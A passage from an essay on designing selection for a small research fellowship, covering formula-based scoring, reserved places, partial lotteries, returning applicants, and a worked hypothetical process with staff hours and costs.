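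Meijer and colleagues describe a compromise in which the expert gives each candidate an overall mark, and the formula combines it with the candidate's other marks. This generally doesn't reduce accuracy unless the overall mark gets a lot of weight. They also mention using a formula to narrow a large pool and judgement to choose among the finalists.

Reserved places for unusual applicants make most sense if researchers' output is very unequal. One exceptional researcher could then justify several disappointing choices, so a low success rate isn't a decisive objection. When MATS added extra routes for people who had failed its composite screen, mentors ranked about a third of the strong coders but only about a tenth of the people whom a language model had recommended. Mentors might use a reserved place for a friend's student, so the programme should define "unusual" before anyone applies.

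The remaining option is a lottery among everyone above a threshold. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began using one for small grants in 2022, partly to reduce assessors' work and the influence of unconscious bias. A lottery doesn't find better people, and *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder who knows how scores relate to quality can always do at least as well without randomising. The paper's case for lotteries applies to funders who don't know this and want to guard against the worst case. The loss in quality can also be small. If a score has a validity of 0.4, drawing four fellows at random from the top eight of 200, instead of taking the top four, lowers their expected quality by about 0.1 standard deviations.

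A lottery could also show how much a fellowship helps people, which an ordinary comparison of admitted and rejected applicants can't. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used a lottery in New Zealand to compare 88 shortlisted researchers who had or hadn't won funding. With four places a year, though, gathering enough data would take a very long time.

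In a lottery with a sharp threshold, a tiny difference in scores can decide who gets into the draw. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found in real review data that changing one review by one point could change a candidate's probability of selection by more than 0.3. They recommend letting the probability rise steadily with the score, from zero for clearly weak candidates to one for clearly strong ones.

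### People who apply again

According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, returning applicants made up 26% of the summer 2026 pool and 46% of those whom mentors ranked. MATS attributes most of their advantage to the early stages, but its table suggests the mentors' stage mattered slightly more. Returning applicants were 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach the empirical mentors and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to be ranked.

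If earlier rounds had sorted people accurately, we might expect returning applicants to be weaker than new ones, since the best of their group would already have been admitted. If they aren't weaker, they may have improved a lot since, earlier rounds may have missed many good people, or mainly those who came close may have applied again. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so it can't tell these explanations apart. It sensibly recommends recording which cohort each returning applicant applied to and the result of that application.

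A programme should keep applicants' earlier marks. If an applicant's work test mark rises from 4 to 8 in a year, that is good evidence of growth. If many applicants get very different marks on two similar tests taken a few months apart, the tests are probably unreliable.

### A complete process for four places

Suppose a theory stream has 200 applicants and four places. The process below uses formats from earlier sections but leaves out a full trial period, which would cost several times as much.

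| Stage | Applicants | Work for staff | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application and writing sample | 200 | Two readers, 10 minutes each | 67 |
| Take-home conceptual task | 60 | Two markers, 15 minutes each, plus discussion of 12 answers | 34 |
| Interview | 20 | Two interviewers, one hour each | 40 |
| References | 20 | Two forms per applicant, two markers, 10 minutes each | 13 |
| Written exchange with the mentor | 8 | Three 20-minute replies and a half-hour call | 12 |
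| Decision | 8 | Three people, two hours each | 6 |
| Feedback and records | | | 12 |
| Total | | | 184 |

The mentor's share is about 34 hours if they do half the interviewing and all of the written exchange. Putting all 200 applicants through the first four stages would take about 700 hours.

Two readers score each applicant's mathematical background and the quality of thought in the writing sample. The 50 applicants with the highest average scores advance, along with five whom only one reader thought exceptional. The programme also draws five at random from the remaining 145.

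All 60 then have three hours to answer an open question, with AI allowed. The markers don't know who wrote each answer or how that person reached this stage. The best 20 go on to an interview, where they first defend their answer and then work on a new problem.

Staff choose eight finalists by averaging the marks for the task, interview and references, after rescaling each set of marks to the same spread. Without rescaling, if interviewers gave marks from 3 to 9 and referees' forms all earned 7 or 8, differences in the average would come mostly from the interview.

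The mentor exchanges ideas with the finalists for two weeks, then gives each a mark that counts toward their score. The table shows hypothetical results after rescaling.

| Finalist | Task | Interview | References | Exchange | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8.00 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.75 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.25 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.25 |
| E | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
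| F | 10 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6.75 |
| G | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.50 |
| H | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |

The programme awards three places by score and reserves one for an unusual applicant, defined beforehand as someone with at least one mark of 9.5 whose average is too low to win a place. A and B get in on their scores. F gets the reserved place for an outstanding answer, despite a poor interview and referees who had little to report.

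C, D and E are too close to separate, and the committee could easily spend its two hours arguing about them. A draw for the last place is better. With a threshold at 7, each would have a one in three chance, but one point less on the task would have left E with none. If each quarter-point difference in score instead changes a candidate's chance by 30 percentage points, C and D have a 43% chance each and E has 13%, so less depends on one mark. The mentor can still refuse to supervise someone, but has to give a written reason before the draw.

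At $150 an hour, the 184 hours cost $27,600, or $6,900 per place. If the whole process has a validity of 0.4, it raises average performance by 0.4 × 2.42 = 0.97 standard deviations, so it pays for itself if one standard deviation of research quality is worth more than about $7,100 per fellow. That threshold seems low for a fellowship that pays each fellow a $19,200 stipend, although the validity of 0.4 is an assumption.

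#### Records that would reveal mistakes

The five random applicants test the first stage. If one of them reached the interview, that would suggest that about 29 of the 145 could have. One round would prove very little, since the 95% confidence interval for one in five runs from about 1% to 72%. Five rounds with the same proportion would narrow the interval to between 7% and 41%, and the programme would then know that its readers were rejecting too many good people.

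To check the later stages, the programme should look up what the 16 rejected interviewees have written after two years and have experts rate it alongside the fellows' work. It should keep each reader's individual marks, including those for people it rejected early, so that it can see which stage went wrong. If a rejected applicant later does excellent work, staff can check whether both readers gave them low marks or one reader's high mark was averaged with a low one.

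Before anyone uses the reserved place, the draw or the mentor's veto, staff should also record whom the score alone would have admitted, which in this example is A, B, C and D. F's later work might turn out worse than that of whichever of C and D missed out. One such case proves nothing, but after ten years of them the programme could decide whether to keep the reserved place.
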